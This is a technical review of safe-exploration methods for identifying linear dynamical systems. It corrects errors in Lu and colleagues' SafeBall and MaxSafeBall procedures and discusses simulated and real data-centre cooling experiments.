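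To test whether an action is safe with high probability, the learner adds c standard deviations to the average state and compares the sum with the limit, choosing c from the normal distribution. Lu and colleagues multiply c by the variance at one point, but use the standard deviation in their later optimisation problem. In the one-variable example, the mistake would make the margin twelve times too small.

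### Adding up the two kinds of failure

If the noise margin is sufficient for every model in the confidence set, a trajectory breaks a constraint with probability at most α + γ, where α is the chance that the set excludes the true model and γ is the chance that noise causes a violation. If both are 0.05, the bound is 10%.

For N trajectories based on the same confidence set, the bound is α + Nγ. The model error counts only once because all the trajectories share it, while the noise is new each time. With 100 trajectories of 20 steps between updates, as in the simulations of Lu and colleagues, keeping the total noise part at 5% requires γ = 0.0005 per trajectory, or 0.000025 per step. This raises c to only 4.1 standard deviations, from 2.8 when each trajectory is allowed 5%, because the tails of the normal distribution fall so quickly. If several variables have limits, the learner must also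 divide the allowance among them.

### Holding one action

The simplest trajectory to analyse is one in which the controller holds the same action. The average then settles at the state x̄ that satisfies x̄ = A x̄ + B u, which gives

x̄ = (I − A)⁻¹ B u

The inverse exists because a matrix with spectral radius below 1 cannot have 1 as an eigenvalue.

The difficulty is how an error in A changes the inverse. Let M = I − Â, let h = ‖M⁻¹‖, and let the true matrix be Â + E with ‖E‖ ≤ ε. Then I − A = M − E, and

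(M − E)⁻¹ − M⁻¹ = (M − E)⁻¹ E M⁻¹

The norm of the right-hand side is at most hε‖(M − E)⁻¹‖. It follows that ‖(M − E)⁻¹‖ is at most h + hε‖(M − E)⁻¹‖, and solving for this norm gives h/(1 − hε). Putting the two together,

‖(M − E)⁻¹ − M⁻¹‖ ≤ h²ε / (1 − hε), provided that hε < 1

Phan (2012) states essentially this bound in *Some quantitative results on Lipschitz inverse and implicit functions theorems*, and *Compressed Sensing off the Grid* (2012) derives it by the same two steps.

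Lu and colleagues print h²ε/‖M‖ instead, in their inequality (14). They start from a bound on the relative change in the inverse, κ(M)‖E‖/‖M‖, where κ(M) = ‖M‖ ‖M⁻¹‖ is the condition number. The ‖M‖ in κ(M) should cancel the ‖M‖ in the denominator, but their result still divides by ‖M‖. Their starting inequality also omits the factor 1/(1 − κ(M)‖E‖/‖M‖), which equals 1/(1 − hε). This factor is required because they divide the change by the norm of the original inverse. The bound without it holds when the change is divided by the norm of the perturbed inverse. An appendix to *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), a paper on editing language models, gives both correct versions.

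The printed bound can therefore be too small when ‖M‖ exceeds 1. For example, if a single variable has coefficient −0.5, then M = 1.5, and with ε = 0.1 the inverse can rise from 0.667 to 0.714, a change of 0.048. The correct bound equals this change exactly, but the printed bound is 0.030. With several variables the mistake may be harmless, because Lu and colleagues use the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which tends to overestimate the size of matrix products.

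When ‖M‖ is small, the printed bound is usually too large. In the one-variable example, M is 0.2, and at ε = 0.05 the printed bound is 6.25, while the correct value is 1.67. But the printed bound stays finite for every ε, whereas the correct bound grows without limit as ε approaches 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the true coefficient could be 1 instead of 0.8, and a constant push would then move the state further at every step.

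The matrix G = (I − A)⁻¹B converts a constant action into the average state at which the system settles. Combining the errors in A and B gives

‖G − Ĝ‖ ≤ hε (1 + h‖B̂‖) / (1 − hε)

and the settled value of variable ℓ is at most [Ĝu]_ℓ plus this number times ‖u‖. Equation (18) in the 2017 paper repeats the bracket mistake of the one-step test. It multiplies the nominal steady state by the error factor when it should add the two, and it also leaves the action out of the nominal term.

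With the corrections, the bound is useful in the one-variable example. At ε = 0.05 the error factor is 0.67, so the settled state is at most 1.67u and constant actions up to 0.60 pass the test. The exact limit is 0.70. The test's limit is lower because the bound allows an error of ε in A and another ε in B, while the ball limits their combined error to ε.

A constant input can violate a safety limit even if the steady state it leads to is safe. Suppose the system is x(t+1) = −0.5 x(t) + 1.5 u(t), starting at 0, and the state must not exceed 1. Holding u = 0.8 eventually brings the state to 0.8, but the first step takes it to 1.2.

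### Any sequence from a ball

Exploration needs varied actions, so the test that matters covers every sequence in a ball of radius δ around the nominal safe action. For each constrained variable ℓ and each step τ from 1 to T, the learner must find the largest value of

[A^τ x(0) + Σ A^(τ−1−t) B u(t)]_ℓ + c · (standard deviation of variable ℓ at step τ)

over all A, B and u(0), …, u(τ−1) that satisfy

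- ‖u(t) − u*‖ ≤ δ at every step,
- ‖[A B] − [Â B̂]‖ ≤ ε in the Frobenius norm,
- spectral radius of A below 1.

Setting c = 0 gives safety in expectation. The ball is safe if no maximum exceeds its limit.

If the learner knew the model, the problem would be easy. Each action enters the sum separately and linearly, so the worst deviation from u* at each step has length δ and points along row ℓ of the corresponding matrix A^k B. With m(τ) for the slack, the margin between the limit and the average state at step τ under the nominal action, the ball is safe in expectation when

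δ · Σ ‖row ℓ of A^k B‖ ≤ m(τ), with k running from 0 to τ − 1

for every τ and ℓ. For the system with coefficients −0.5 and 1.5, the sum approaches 3 over a long horizon, so the safe radius around u* = 0 is 1/3. Constant actions up to 2/3 are safe. The ball must be smaller because it contains the sequence that alternates between δ and −δ, which pushes the state at its own rhythm.

Uncertainty about the model makes the problem non-convex. The objective multiplies B by the actions and both by powers of A, so it is a polynomial of degree up to τ + 1, even without the noise term. It can have several local maxima, and a search that finds a lower one may misclassify an unsafe ball as safe. For example, suppose the unknown coefficient b lies between −0.1 and 0.2, the action u lies between −1 and 1, and the product bu must not exceed 0.15. At b = −0.1 and u = −1 the product is 0.1, and changing either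 number alone lowers it. A search that improves one number at a time stops there and misses the product of 0.2 at b = 0.2 and u = 1, which exceeds the limit.

The stability condition is also non-convex. The matrices [[0, 3], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [3, 0]] both have spectral radius 0, but their average has spectral radius 1.5. Finding two stable models in a search therefore doesn't guarantee that the models between them are stable.

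Ahmadi and colleagues object that the 2017 method relies on non-convex optimisation, which isn't guaranteed to find the maximum. They also object that it needs a separate computation for every time step and coordinate, so it cannot cover an infinite horizon. Their own exact convex tests avoid the first problem for horizons of one and two steps. The researchers use these tests to find safe starting states of a system without free actions.

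### A closed-form bound and how loose it is

Lu and colleagues first try to replace the maximisation with a formula. The main task is to limit how far A^k can be from Â^k. Writing A = Â − E and expanding the power gives products of Â and E in every possible order. Bounding each product by the product of the norms, and adding them up, gives

‖A^k − Â^k‖ ≤ (‖Â‖ + ε)^k − ‖Â‖^k

This bound is valid but can be useless when the norm of Â exceeds 1. In a 20-step trajectory, the highest power that multiplies an action is k = 19. With ‖Â‖ = 1.5 and ε = 0.02, the bound for that power is about 630.

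A system as ordinary as five separate variables, each with coefficient 0.67, has a Frobenius norm of 1.5. The largest possible change in A^19 for this system is below 0.0004, which the formula overstates by a factor of more than a million. Using the norm amounts to assuming that the system grows by half at every step, when it shrinks by a third. The formula also allows a different worst model for each term in the sum over time, although the real system has only one. Lu and colleagues recognise that their bound is quite loose and use a numerical search instead.

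Mania and colleagues prove a bound that uses the decay rate. If ‖Â^k‖ ≤ Cρ^k for every k, then

‖A^k − Â^k‖ ≤ k C² (ρ + Cε)^(k−1) ε

For the five separate variables, with C = 1 and ρ = 0.67, the bound is 0.0005. Even for a system with C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, and the same ε and k, it is 0.5. The learner can use the bound because C and ρ describe the known estimate Â.

The same result limits ‖A^k‖ itself to C(ρ + Cε)^k. If ρ + Cε is below 1, every model in the ball is stable, and one can add up the limits over an infinite horizon. Starting from rest with u* = 0, no sequence of actions in the ball can then bring the average state further from zero than

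δ C (‖B̂‖ + ε) / (1 − ρ − Cε)

At ε = 0.05 in the one-variable example, this certifies a radius of 0.60. A formula that uses the decay rate instead of the norm can therefore do reasonably well, at least when C is not large.

The errors in the printed formulas do not affect the 2017 experiments. These experiments use the numerical search on the joint problem, where the reversed time order does not change a ball.

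### The exact safe radius in one variable

The one-variable example allows an exact solution. Write a and b for the two unknown coefficients, with estimates 0.8 and 0.2. As long as both are positive in every plausible model, the worst sequence in the ball is the constant action δ, and the average state rises towards bδ/(1 − a). It stays below 1 over any horizon if bδ ≤ 1 − a, which is the same as

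a + bδ ≤ 1

This condition is linear in a and b, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies again:

0.8 + 0.2δ + ε√(1 + δ²) ≤ 1

The left-hand side is the worst case after one step from the limit, x = 1, with action δ. If the average stays within the limit from there under every plausible model, it also does so from any lower state. Solving for δ gives the following radii over a long horizon.

| Error radius ε | Worst plausible a | Worst plausible b | Safe radius δ |
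|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.207 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 0.815 | 0.213 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.841 | 0.229 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.241 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0 |

As ε grows, more of the worst-case error is in a, because a larger a makes the system settle more slowly and the effects of each push accumulate for longer. At ε = 0.2, a = 1 becomes plausible and no positive radius is safe. Requiring a spectral radius below 1 does not help, since a can still be arbitrarily close to 1. If the operators knew that a was at most 0.95, however, the safe radius at ε = 0.2 would be 0.15.

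A short horizon also helps, because a nearly unstable system takes time to drift. The horizon matters most when the model is poor. Shortening it to T = 20 raises the radius from zero to 0.21 at ε = 0.2, but only from 0.70 to 0.72 at ε = 0.05.

The earlier calculation of ε used actions between −0.45 and 0.45, the range that an error radius of 0.1 permits. After 400 transitions, the error radius was 0.051, which permits actions between −0.69 and 0.69. Using the ellipse instead of the ball would widen this range to between −0.73 and 0.73. The gain is modest because the worst error lies mostly in a, the coefficient that the data determine less well.

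In general, a positive radius over a long horizon requires ε to be smaller than 1 − â, where â is the estimate of a. A system that settles slowly therefore needs a more accurate model. Simchowitz and colleagues found that such a system is also easier to estimate, but this advantage is too small to make up for the extra accuracy needed. Without actions, reducing the standard error of a to 1 − a takes 9 transitions at a = 0.8 and about 200 at a = 0.99, and a high-confidence bound of the same size takes more.

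### Adding a margin for noise

The radii in the table keep only the average state within the limit. If the noise is normally distributed, keeping each step safe with probability 99.9% requires the average state to stay 3.09 standard deviations, or 3.09 × 0.083 = 0.26, inside the limit. Even when the learner knows the model exactly, noise therefore reduces the safe radius from 1 to 0.74, about as much as an error radius between 0.02 and 0.05 would.

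The two effects reinforce each other because a plausible model with a larger a has both a higher steady state and a larger variance. At ε = 0.05, requiring a 99.9% probability of safety at each step under every plausible model reduces the radius from 0.70 to about 0.50.

With the model known, allowing a 0.25% chance of violation at each of 20 steps keeps the whole trajectory safe with at least 95% probability and gives a radius of 0.77. Dividing γ by T in this way is conservative because it counts overlapping violations more than once, and because it allows the same risk at every step even though a trajectory that starts at rest has almost none at first. Under a constant action of 0.77, the chance of a violation is below one in a billion at step 5 and about 0.18% at step 20. The chances over all 20 steps add up to about 1%, a fifth of the 5% allowed.

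Random exploration is even safer. If the learner draws each action uniformly from the ball of radius 0.74, the state has a long-run mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.17, so the limit is six standard deviations from the mean. The ball must be this small only because the guarantee also covers the one sequence of actions that pushes the state towards the limit at every step. Random draws almost never produce that sequence.

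## Computing the safe ball and enlarging it

To test a ball of actions, the learner needs the highest value that a constrained variable can reach under any plausible model and any sequence of actions from the ball. This value has no exact formula when there are several state variables, so Lu and colleagues search for it numerically. Their SafeBall procedure tests a single radius δ, and MaxSafeBall calls SafeBall repeatedly to find the largest radius that passes.

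### SafeBall

The inputs are the estimates Â and B̂, the error radius ε, the known safe action u*, the radius δ and the horizon T. For each step τ from 1 to T, SafeBall runs a separate search for a violation at that step. A search starts from a random A, a random B and random actions u(0), …, u(τ−1). It then improves them in turn, each time holding the others fixed and pushing variable ℓ as high as possible:

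1. Improve B. The variable depends linearly on B, so the best B lies as far from B̂ as the constraint permits, in the direction of the matrix G = Σ (row ℓ of A^(τ−1−t))ᵀ u(t)ᵀ.
2. Improve the actions. Each action moves a distance δ from u*, in the direction of row ℓ of A^(τ−1−t) B.
3. Improve A. The variable is a polynomial in the entries of A, with no formula for its maximum. SafeBall uses gradient ascent, which takes small steps in the direction in which the variable rises fastest, while keeping A within the limits on ε and the spectral radius.

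The search repeats these steps until it meets the user's stopping rule. SafeBall rejects the radius if the variable then exceeds its limit, and accepts it if none of the T searches finds a violation. The printed procedure checks only one variable, which was enough for the simulated cooling unit. With several constrained variables, it must run the searches for each one.

There is a mistake in the first step as printed. It moves B the full distance ε from B̂, but A and B share one error allowance:

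‖A − Â‖² + ‖B − B̂‖² ≤ ε²

If B uses all of the allowed error, A must equal Â. In the one-variable example with ε = 0.05, the search would then cover only a = 0.8 and b = 0.25. Over a long horizon it would accept radii up to 0.80, although the exact limit is 0.70.

Limiting B's error to what A has left over, √(ε² − ‖A − Â‖²), restores the constraint, but B then uses the whole remainder in its first update, so A can never move further from Â than it was at its random start. A search that starts at a = 0.81 sets b = 0.249 and then accepts radii up to 0.76. It is better to take a gradient step on A and B together and scale the combined error back to ε whenever it is larger. In the one-variable example, this finds the true worst case over a long horizon from any start. Lu and colleagues may have handled the error allowance differently in their code.

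The search can also leave out the actions, because the second step gives the exact worst actions for any model. For the cooling unit over 20 steps, this reduces the number of unknowns from 75 to 35. To check a single action sequence instead of a ball, the learner keeps the actions fixed and searches only over A and B.

### MaxSafeBall

MaxSafeBall starts from a small radius δ₀ and doubles it until SafeBall finds a violation. The last radius that passed becomes the lower end l of an interval, and the radius that failed becomes the upper end h. MaxSafeBall then bisects the interval until it is no wider than a tolerance ω, and returns l.

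The printed bisection cannot do this. Its only instruction is δ ← (h − l)/2, which leaves out the lower end of the interval and never calls SafeBall. Since l and h never change, the loop never ends. The correct step is

δ ← (l + h)/2; if SafeBall accepts δ, then l ← δ, otherwise h ← δ

In the one-variable example, let ε = 0.05, T = 20, δ₀ = 0.1 and ω = 0.05, and suppose every search finds the true worst case. The radii 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 pass and 0.8 fails. Bisection then tries 0.6 and 0.7, which pass, and 0.75, which fails, so MaxSafeBall returns 0.7. The exact limit for this horizon is 0.72. The step as printed in the paper would have set δ to 0.2 at every iteration.

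Bisection works because every ball inside a safe ball is also safe, so there is a single threshold between safe and unsafe radii. SafeBall's answers may be inconsistent with a single threshold, because a search may miss a violation at radius 0.75 after finding one at 0.7.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

A violation found by SafeBall consists of a specific model and sequence of actions. Anyone can check that the model lies within ε of the estimate and that the actions break the limit under that model. The violation proves that not every model in the confidence set is safe, though the true system may still be.

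When SafeBall finds no violation, there may be none, or the search may have stopped at a local maximum below the limit. The search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, but a proof of safety needs an upper bound. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they approximate a lower bound, but the learner still explores every ball that passes. Ahmadi and colleagues' objection to non-convex optimisation applies here. Apart from the tolerance ω, every search error is in the unsafe direction, because a missed violation can only make the ball larger.

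Lu and colleagues suggest random restarts to find better local maxima. These help if a reasonable share of starting points leads to the worst case. In the earlier example of the product bu, a search might start from a random action and optimise b first. It then finds the violation at 0.2 if the action is positive, but stops at the harmless maximum of 0.1 if the action is negative. Half of all starts therefore miss the violation, but the chance that ten independent starts all miss it is about 0.1%.

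For a real system, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to the violation. If the share is one in a thousand, the learner needs about 3,000 restarts for a 95% chance of finding the violation, and with 35 unknown parameters the share could be smaller. The learner also repeats the search for every time step, constraint, trial radius and update. Neither α nor γ includes the chance that one of these searches fails, so the stated confidence holds only if they all succeed. Replacing the search with a convex program that bounds the worst case from above removes this condition.

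### Exploring and enlarging

The learner repeats the loop with the radius from MaxSafeBall, and data from the larger ball reduce ε faster. In the one-variable example, reaching ε = 0.02 takes about 2,600 samples with uniform random actions from a ball of radius 0.45, and about 1,500 from one of radius 0.70. The state's variance limits accuracy here. The larger ball multiplies the variance of the actions by 2.4 but that of the state by only 1.7, because part of the state's variance comes from noise.

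The table shows the loop from a starting radius of 0.1, with an update after every 400 samples. Its values use the large-sample formula for ε, the exact safe radius over a long horizon, and safety in expectation.

| Samples so far | Radius of the last 400 actions | Error radius ε | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.42 |
| 800 | 0.42 | 0.042 | 0.74 |
| 1,200 | 0.74 | 0.028 | 0.82 |
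| 1,600 | 0.82 | 0.022 | 0.86 |

The learner reaches ε = 0.02 after about 1,760 samples, compared with about 11,200 if it never enlarged the ball. Most of the reduction comes from the first two enlargements. After that, the radius approaches 1, its limit for a perfectly known model, and the data improve more slowly.

The starting ball must already be known to be safe, because data from u* alone cannot certify it. In the example, the learner needs about 140 samples from inside the ball of radius 0.1 before the test certifies even that ball. Until then, the operators must have other grounds for treating it as safe, perhaps crude limits on how strongly the system can respond.

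A very cautious start requires many samples. When the starting radius δ₀ is small, it takes about 1.1/δ₀² samples to bring ε below 0.2, where the test first certifies a positive radius in this example. That is about 110 samples for δ₀ = 0.1 and about 11,000 for δ₀ = 0.01.

### Several balls

The nominal safe action is often a poor centre for exploration, because it may lie much closer to unsafe actions on one side than on the other. Lu and colleagues therefore also grow balls around other actions. At each update they pick an existing ball at random, choose two random actions on its surface and run MaxSafeBall around each. They keep a new ball if its radius exceeds a minimum. The starting radius around a new centre is not known to be safe, since part of the new ball lies outside the old one, so safety here depends entirely on SafeBall's first test.

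In the one-variable example, the gain is large because x has only an upper limit. At ε = 0.05, the ball around zero has its lower edge at −0.70. A ball centred there has radius 1.40 over a long horizon and permits every action from −2.1 to 0.70. If u is a cut in cooling, negative actions mean extra cooling, which costs money but doesn't cause overheating. In the simulated cooling tests, exploring from several balls took fewer samples to reach a given model error than exploring from one.

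The learner must not switch between balls during a trajectory. Take the system x(t+1) = −0.5 x(t) + 1.5 u(t), starting at 0 with a limit of 1. Holding u at either 0.6 or −0.6 is safe, and each action has a safe ball around it. But applying −0.6 and then 0.6 takes the state to −0.9 and then to 1.35, above the limit. Lu and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the actions in a sequence from the same ball.

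The learner can combine safe balls by averaging them. Under any given model the constraints are linear in the actions, so the average of two safe action sequences is also safe. If two balls are safe from the same starting state, the ball with their average centre and average radius is therefore also safe, and the learner doesn't need another search to find it.

### Choosing actions inside the ball

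Lu and colleagues draw actions uniformly from the ball. The same guarantee covers any other choice inside it, and some choices are much more informative. In the one-variable example with a ball of radius 0.70, a learner that uses only the two extreme actions, choosing the sign at random at every step, reaches ε = 0.02 after about 610 samples instead of 1,500. If it keeps the previous sign with probability 0.85, it needs only about 280, because the action changes less often and the state has time to respond, so the state varies more.

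The first of these improvements comes from larger actions and shrinks as the number of actions grows. Drawing from the surface of the ball instead of its interior triples the variance when there is one action but only doubles it when there are two, as in the cooling unit. The second improvement comes from timing, but it reduces the safety margin. Long runs of the same action bring the average state close to 0.70, which is only 3.6 standard deviations of noise below the limit. A test for safety in expectation does not account for this smaller margin.

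Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020), in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, study how to design inputs for stable systems when only the inputs' average energy is limited. They mainly treat the case where B is known and A is not. Their algorithm applies random noise for the first 100 steps and estimates A. It then computes a periodic input that would maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the state's covariance if the estimate were correct. It applies this input with some added noise, estimates A again from all the data and designs a new input. Each round is three times as long as the one before. They prove that, when very high confidence is required, no algorithm can reduce the number of samples needed by more than a constant factor.

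Random noise cannot match this rate, even with the best possible covariance. Wagenmaker and Jamieson give an example with d state variables, A = (1 − 1/d)I and B = I, where the best noise needs on the order of d times as many samples. This system amplifies a constant input d times, which multiplies its energy by d². Independent random inputs partly cancel, so the system multiplies their energy by only about d/2. A periodic input can concentrate its energy at low frequencies, whereas independent noise spreads it over all frequencies.

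In simulations with systems of four to six state variables, the designed inputs clearly outperformed noise and did nearly as well as inputs designed with full knowledge of the system. For one slowly responding system, leaving B unknown as well made hardly any difference, and the learner did best when it put all its energy into the periodic input. Finding the best input is again a non-convex problem, which Wagenmaker and Jamieson solve from a single random start. A poor solution requires more samples but doesn't endanger the system.

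These results don't apply directly to safe exploration, because the method doesn't constrain the state, and the slow inputs it favours also move the state furthest. The learner could restrict the design to actions inside the certified ball, or run SafeBall on the designed sequence alone. The second option may permit larger actions, because the test no longer covers the worst sequence in a ball. Both options still have the weakness of the local search.

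Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, ask when designing inputs is worth the effort. Their learner must identify the true system from a finite set of candidates. For each wrong candidate, they compute a matrix W that measures how strongly each input direction separates its predictions from those of the true system. With one wrong candidate, the separation depends on the largest eigenvalue of W for the best input, but only on the average eigenvalue for random noise. Design therefore helps most when a few directions separate the predictions much more strongly than the rest.

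In one of their examples, the candidates differ only in one entry of A, which is either 0.1 or 0.2, and the system has d further inputs unrelated to this entry. Random input noise divides its energy equally among all d + 1 inputs. When the input contributes much more than the process noise, random input noise therefore needs about d + 1 times as many samples to distinguish the candidates as an input that uses only the relevant direction.

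They also compared both situations in simulations of a system with three state variables and two inputs. With four candidates that differed in a few known places, designed inputs did much better than noise. With 20 candidates drawn at random around the true system, the advantage was much smaller. The design criterion of Wagenmaker and Jamieson, which does not use the candidate set, did better than noise but worse than the designed inputs in the first case, and about as well as noise in the second.

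This suggests that design is most valuable when the operators already know much of the model. A learner uncertain about all 35 parameters of the cooling unit has less to gain from aiming at particular directions. It can still benefit from slow inputs if the system responds slowly, as in Wagenmaker and Jamieson's example, where every entry of A is also unknown.

### Growing a safe set for nonlinear systems

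Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, apply the idea of a growing safe set to nonlinear, continuous-time systems with random disturbances. They describe each control policy by m numbers, for example the directions in which a vehicle accelerates during successive intervals. The learner starts with at least one policy known to be safe and looks for others.

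The method makes three main assumptions:

- The initial safe policy keeps the system in the safe region with a required probability, say 90%, at each time up to some horizon.
- At least one known policy brings the system, with high probability, to a region from which the learner can reset it. This allows repeated runs from the same starting distribution.
- The probability density of the state changes smoothly with the policy, the time and the state. To set the confidence bounds, the learner must also know an upper limit on how rapidly the safety and reset probabilities vary.

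The learner runs a chosen policy Q times and estimates the density of the state, which gives the probabilities of being safe and of being resettable. It then fits these probabilities across all policies and times by kernel regression, which predicts a value from those observed at similar inputs. The regression also gives an uncertainty, which grows with the distance from the data. The learner subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from each predicted probability. A policy becomes available when these lowered probabilities still meet the requirements. The learner next tries the available policy with the greatest uncertainty, and it stops when the uncertainty is below a tolerance η everywhere in the available set.

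The method computes the lower bound on safety directly, whereas SafeBall has to search for a worst-case model. The learner optimises only to choose the next policy, so a poor local maximum slows learning but does not weaken the safety guarantee.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy tried meets the safety and reset requirements, and the final errors in the density and in both probabilities are proportional to the tolerance η. If the dynamics are smooth enough, the learner tries at most a constant times η⁻³ policies. The number of runs per policy must grow with the number of policies tried, N, and N³ runs per policy are enough, up to constants and logarithms. The total number of runs can then grow like η⁻¹², so halving the tolerance could take about 4,000 times as many runs.

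The guarantee covers each moment separately, not the whole trajectory. If a policy is safe with probability 90% at each of 20 moments and the violations are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 88%. The 2017 definition of safety with high probability is stricter because it limits the chance of any violation over the whole trajectory.

The experiments simulate a vehicle moving in a square 20 units wide, with strong random disturbances around one point. The learner tried 1,000 policies and estimated each one's probabilities from 200 simulated runs. Looser safety requirements let it explore a wider range of policies and learn faster. The mean squared error of its safety predictions over 1,000 policies was 0.70 with a 90% safety requirement, 0.37 with a 50% requirement, and 0.002 with none. An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, but it probably comes mostly from underestimating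 safety, because kernel regression predicts values near zero for policies far from its data.

The computation took about 32 minutes on a laptop. Brogat-Motte and colleagues used judgement, not proven limits on the dynamics, to set the parameters that control safe exploration. Even for extremely smooth dynamics, the theorem requires the number of runs per policy to grow at least in proportion to the number of policies, and it doesn't specify its constants. The experiments show that the growing set works in one simulated case, without establishing that the conditions of the guarantee were met.

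## Tests on data-centre cooling

Lu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated fan coil, a unit that blows air past pipes of chilled water. They took a model of one unit at a Google data centre, including the influence of nearby units, modified it and rescaled its variables. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so a trajectory of T = 20 steps takes ten minutes. The spectral radius of A is 0.90, and only one of the five state variables has a limit. The nominal safe action u* is (1.833, 1.857), in rescaled units of fan speed and water flow.

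### How accurate the model must be

In the first experiment, Lu and colleagues measured how the safe radius depends on the error radius ε. They centred the set of plausible models on the true parameters and ran MaxSafeBall, their search for the largest safe ball, for values of ε from 0 to 0.0425. The radius fell fastest at small ε, as it does in the one-variable example, and reached 0.2375 at ε = 0.0425, above which the search certified no ball. The true parameters have a norm of 1.974, so an ε of 0.0425 is a relative error of 2.15%.

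The sudden drop from 0.2375 to zero is odd, and Lu and colleagues do not explain it. With a fixed horizon, the exact worst case normally changes gradually with ε, so the radius should shrink to zero gradually too. The value 0.2375 is also inconsistent with their stated settings, because a search that doubles from 0.1 and then bisects to a tolerance of 0.05 can return 0.20 or 0.25, but nothing in between. They probably used a finer tolerance in their code.

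The required accuracy of about 2% is demanding, perhaps largely because the method uses a ball of models. The nominal action u* has a length of 2.61, so a model error of 0.0425 can shift the predicted state by 0.11 in a single step, even if the learner always uses u*. But most of the data come from near u*, where the learner can predict the next state very accurately.

The confidence ellipsoid takes this into account. For the average data point z, zᵀQ⁻¹z is at most 1, so the ellipsoid's one-step margin there is at most σ√(F⁻¹/n). With the second experiment's noise level, σ = 0.01, and 10,000 samples, this bound is 0.0004, over 250 times smaller than the ball's margin. A test based on the ellipsoid would therefore probably certify a ball around u* much earlier.

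### One ball or several

In the second experiment, two learners started without knowing the parameters. Each updated its model and safe balls after every 100 trajectories. One explored a single growing ball around u*, while the other explored up to 14 balls and kept a new one only if its radius exceeded 0.2. The table shows the errors after 1,000 trajectories, or 20,000 samples.

| | One ball | Up to 14 balls |
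|---|---|---|
| Error radius ε, at 95% confidence | 0.0305 | 0.0224 |
| Actual error | 0.0075 | 0.0045 |
| Ratio of the two | 4.1 | 5.0 |

Exploring several balls reduced ε by about as much as collecting 85% more data would have. The formula for ε implies that the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance was about 0.0005 with one ball and 0.0009 with several. Random actions from a ball of radius 0.1 have a variance of 0.0025 in each coordinate, which is more than either eigenvalue. The poorly measured direction must therefore be some combination of the state variables, and the extra balls helped by moving the state over a wider range.

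The smaller ε also allowed the original ball around u* to grow larger when the learner used several balls. The difference between the two methods narrowed with more data, and after about 50,000 samples the balls grew more slowly in both cases. Lu and colleagues give one value per method and don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

### How conservative the bound is

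The error radius was four to five times the actual error. Since the error shrinks like 1/√n, closing this gap with more data would take 16 to 25 times as many samples. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a bound that holds with 95% probability must be larger than a typical error.

The chi-squared distributions behind the bound give a rough idea of how much is avoidable. The bound uses d F⁻¹ = 92 for this system. If the data determined all seven directions equally well, the squared error in the same units would average 35, and the bound would typically be 1.6 times the actual error. If nearly all the error lay in one poorly measured direction, the squared error would average 5, one for each row of the matrix, and the ratio of bound to error would typically be 4.3. The observed ratios of 4.1 and 5.0 are much closer to the second case.

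In that case, the correct 95% radius would use 11.1 instead of 92. This would make the radius 2.9 times smaller, and the learner could reach any given ε with about an eighth of the data. The remaining factor of 1.4 to 1.7 is the normal difference between a 95% limit and the error in a particular run.

### How long the exploration takes

At 30 seconds per step, 20,000 samples take about 166 hours, or almost seven days, on one fan coil. This excludes the time between trajectories, when the operators apply u* until the system settles. With a spectral radius of 0.90, the slowest part of a disturbance takes 22 steps, or 11 minutes, to shrink to a tenth of its size. This is longer than a trajectory, so resets would roughly double the total time.

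Most of this time may pass before the learner can certify any ball. If ε scales as 1/√n and is 0.0305 at 20,000 samples, a single ball reaches a cut-off of ε = 0.0425 after about 10,300 samples, or 86 hours. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same cut-off as in the first experiment, and Lu and colleagues don't say whether the two experiments use the same safety threshold. It is more likely too low than too high, because the early data come from a smaller ball and contain less information per sample.

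Lu and colleagues expect exploration to be much faster in practice. A data centre has many fan coils, and the learner could explore several at once. It also doesn't need an accurate model of conditions that a good controller would never produce. But they note that fan coils can interact significantly, so if neighbouring units explore at the same time, the learner must test their actions jointly. A ball of actions is judged safe for one unit on the assumption that the others behave as the model predicts.

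### What the simulation leaves out

Both experiments test only safety in expectation. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the 20,000 simulated steps broke the constraint, although they could easily have counted them. They also do not check the accepted balls against the true model. The worst sequence of actions has an exact formula when the model is known, so this check would have shown whether the local search had accepted a ball that was unsafe on the true system.

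The simulated system satisfies all the method's assumptions, so the results show how much data the method needs under ideal conditions. They provide no evidence on how well the guarantee holds on real equipment.

### Exploration on a real server floor

Lazic and colleagues ran their random exploration on a real server floor with many dozens of cooling units. They kept each setting within a range based on historical data. They also limited how much it could change in each 30-second step, because abrupt changes can wear out the hardware.

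The published method does not use an error radius or a worst-case test. Even after exploration, the controller has hard limits only on its own settings. It has targets for temperature and air pressure, with a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation.

A range for each setting does not establish that every combination within those ranges is safe. Historical records may show that each fan has run slowly at some time, but not what happens when all of them run slowly together. Independent random changes make that combination unlikely but not impossible. A peer reviewer asked Lazic and colleagues whether limiting the step size was the only precaution or they also monitored temperatures at critical points. The paper describes limits on the range and the step size, but no rule for stopping exploration when the air gets too warm.

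Exploration lasted three hours, compared with 166 in the simulation. This gave only 360 steps, but the cooling units shared model parameters, so the learner could pool their data. With 50 units, for example, it would have had 18,000 observations, close to the 20,000 in the simulation. Lazic and colleagues also used the floor layout to leave out most connections between distant units. They predicted each cold-aisle temperature (the temperature of the air entering the servers) from at most the six closest units.

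They then compared this model with two others, running each for about a day. They trained one on a week of records from the existing controllers, and the other on three hours of data from a controller that always chose the best action according to its current model. To make the comparison fairer, they looked at periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. The average cost was 110 for the model trained on three hours of exploration data, 118 for the one trained on historical records and 140 for the third. The exploration model also had the lowest cost at every combination of water temperature and server load they examined.

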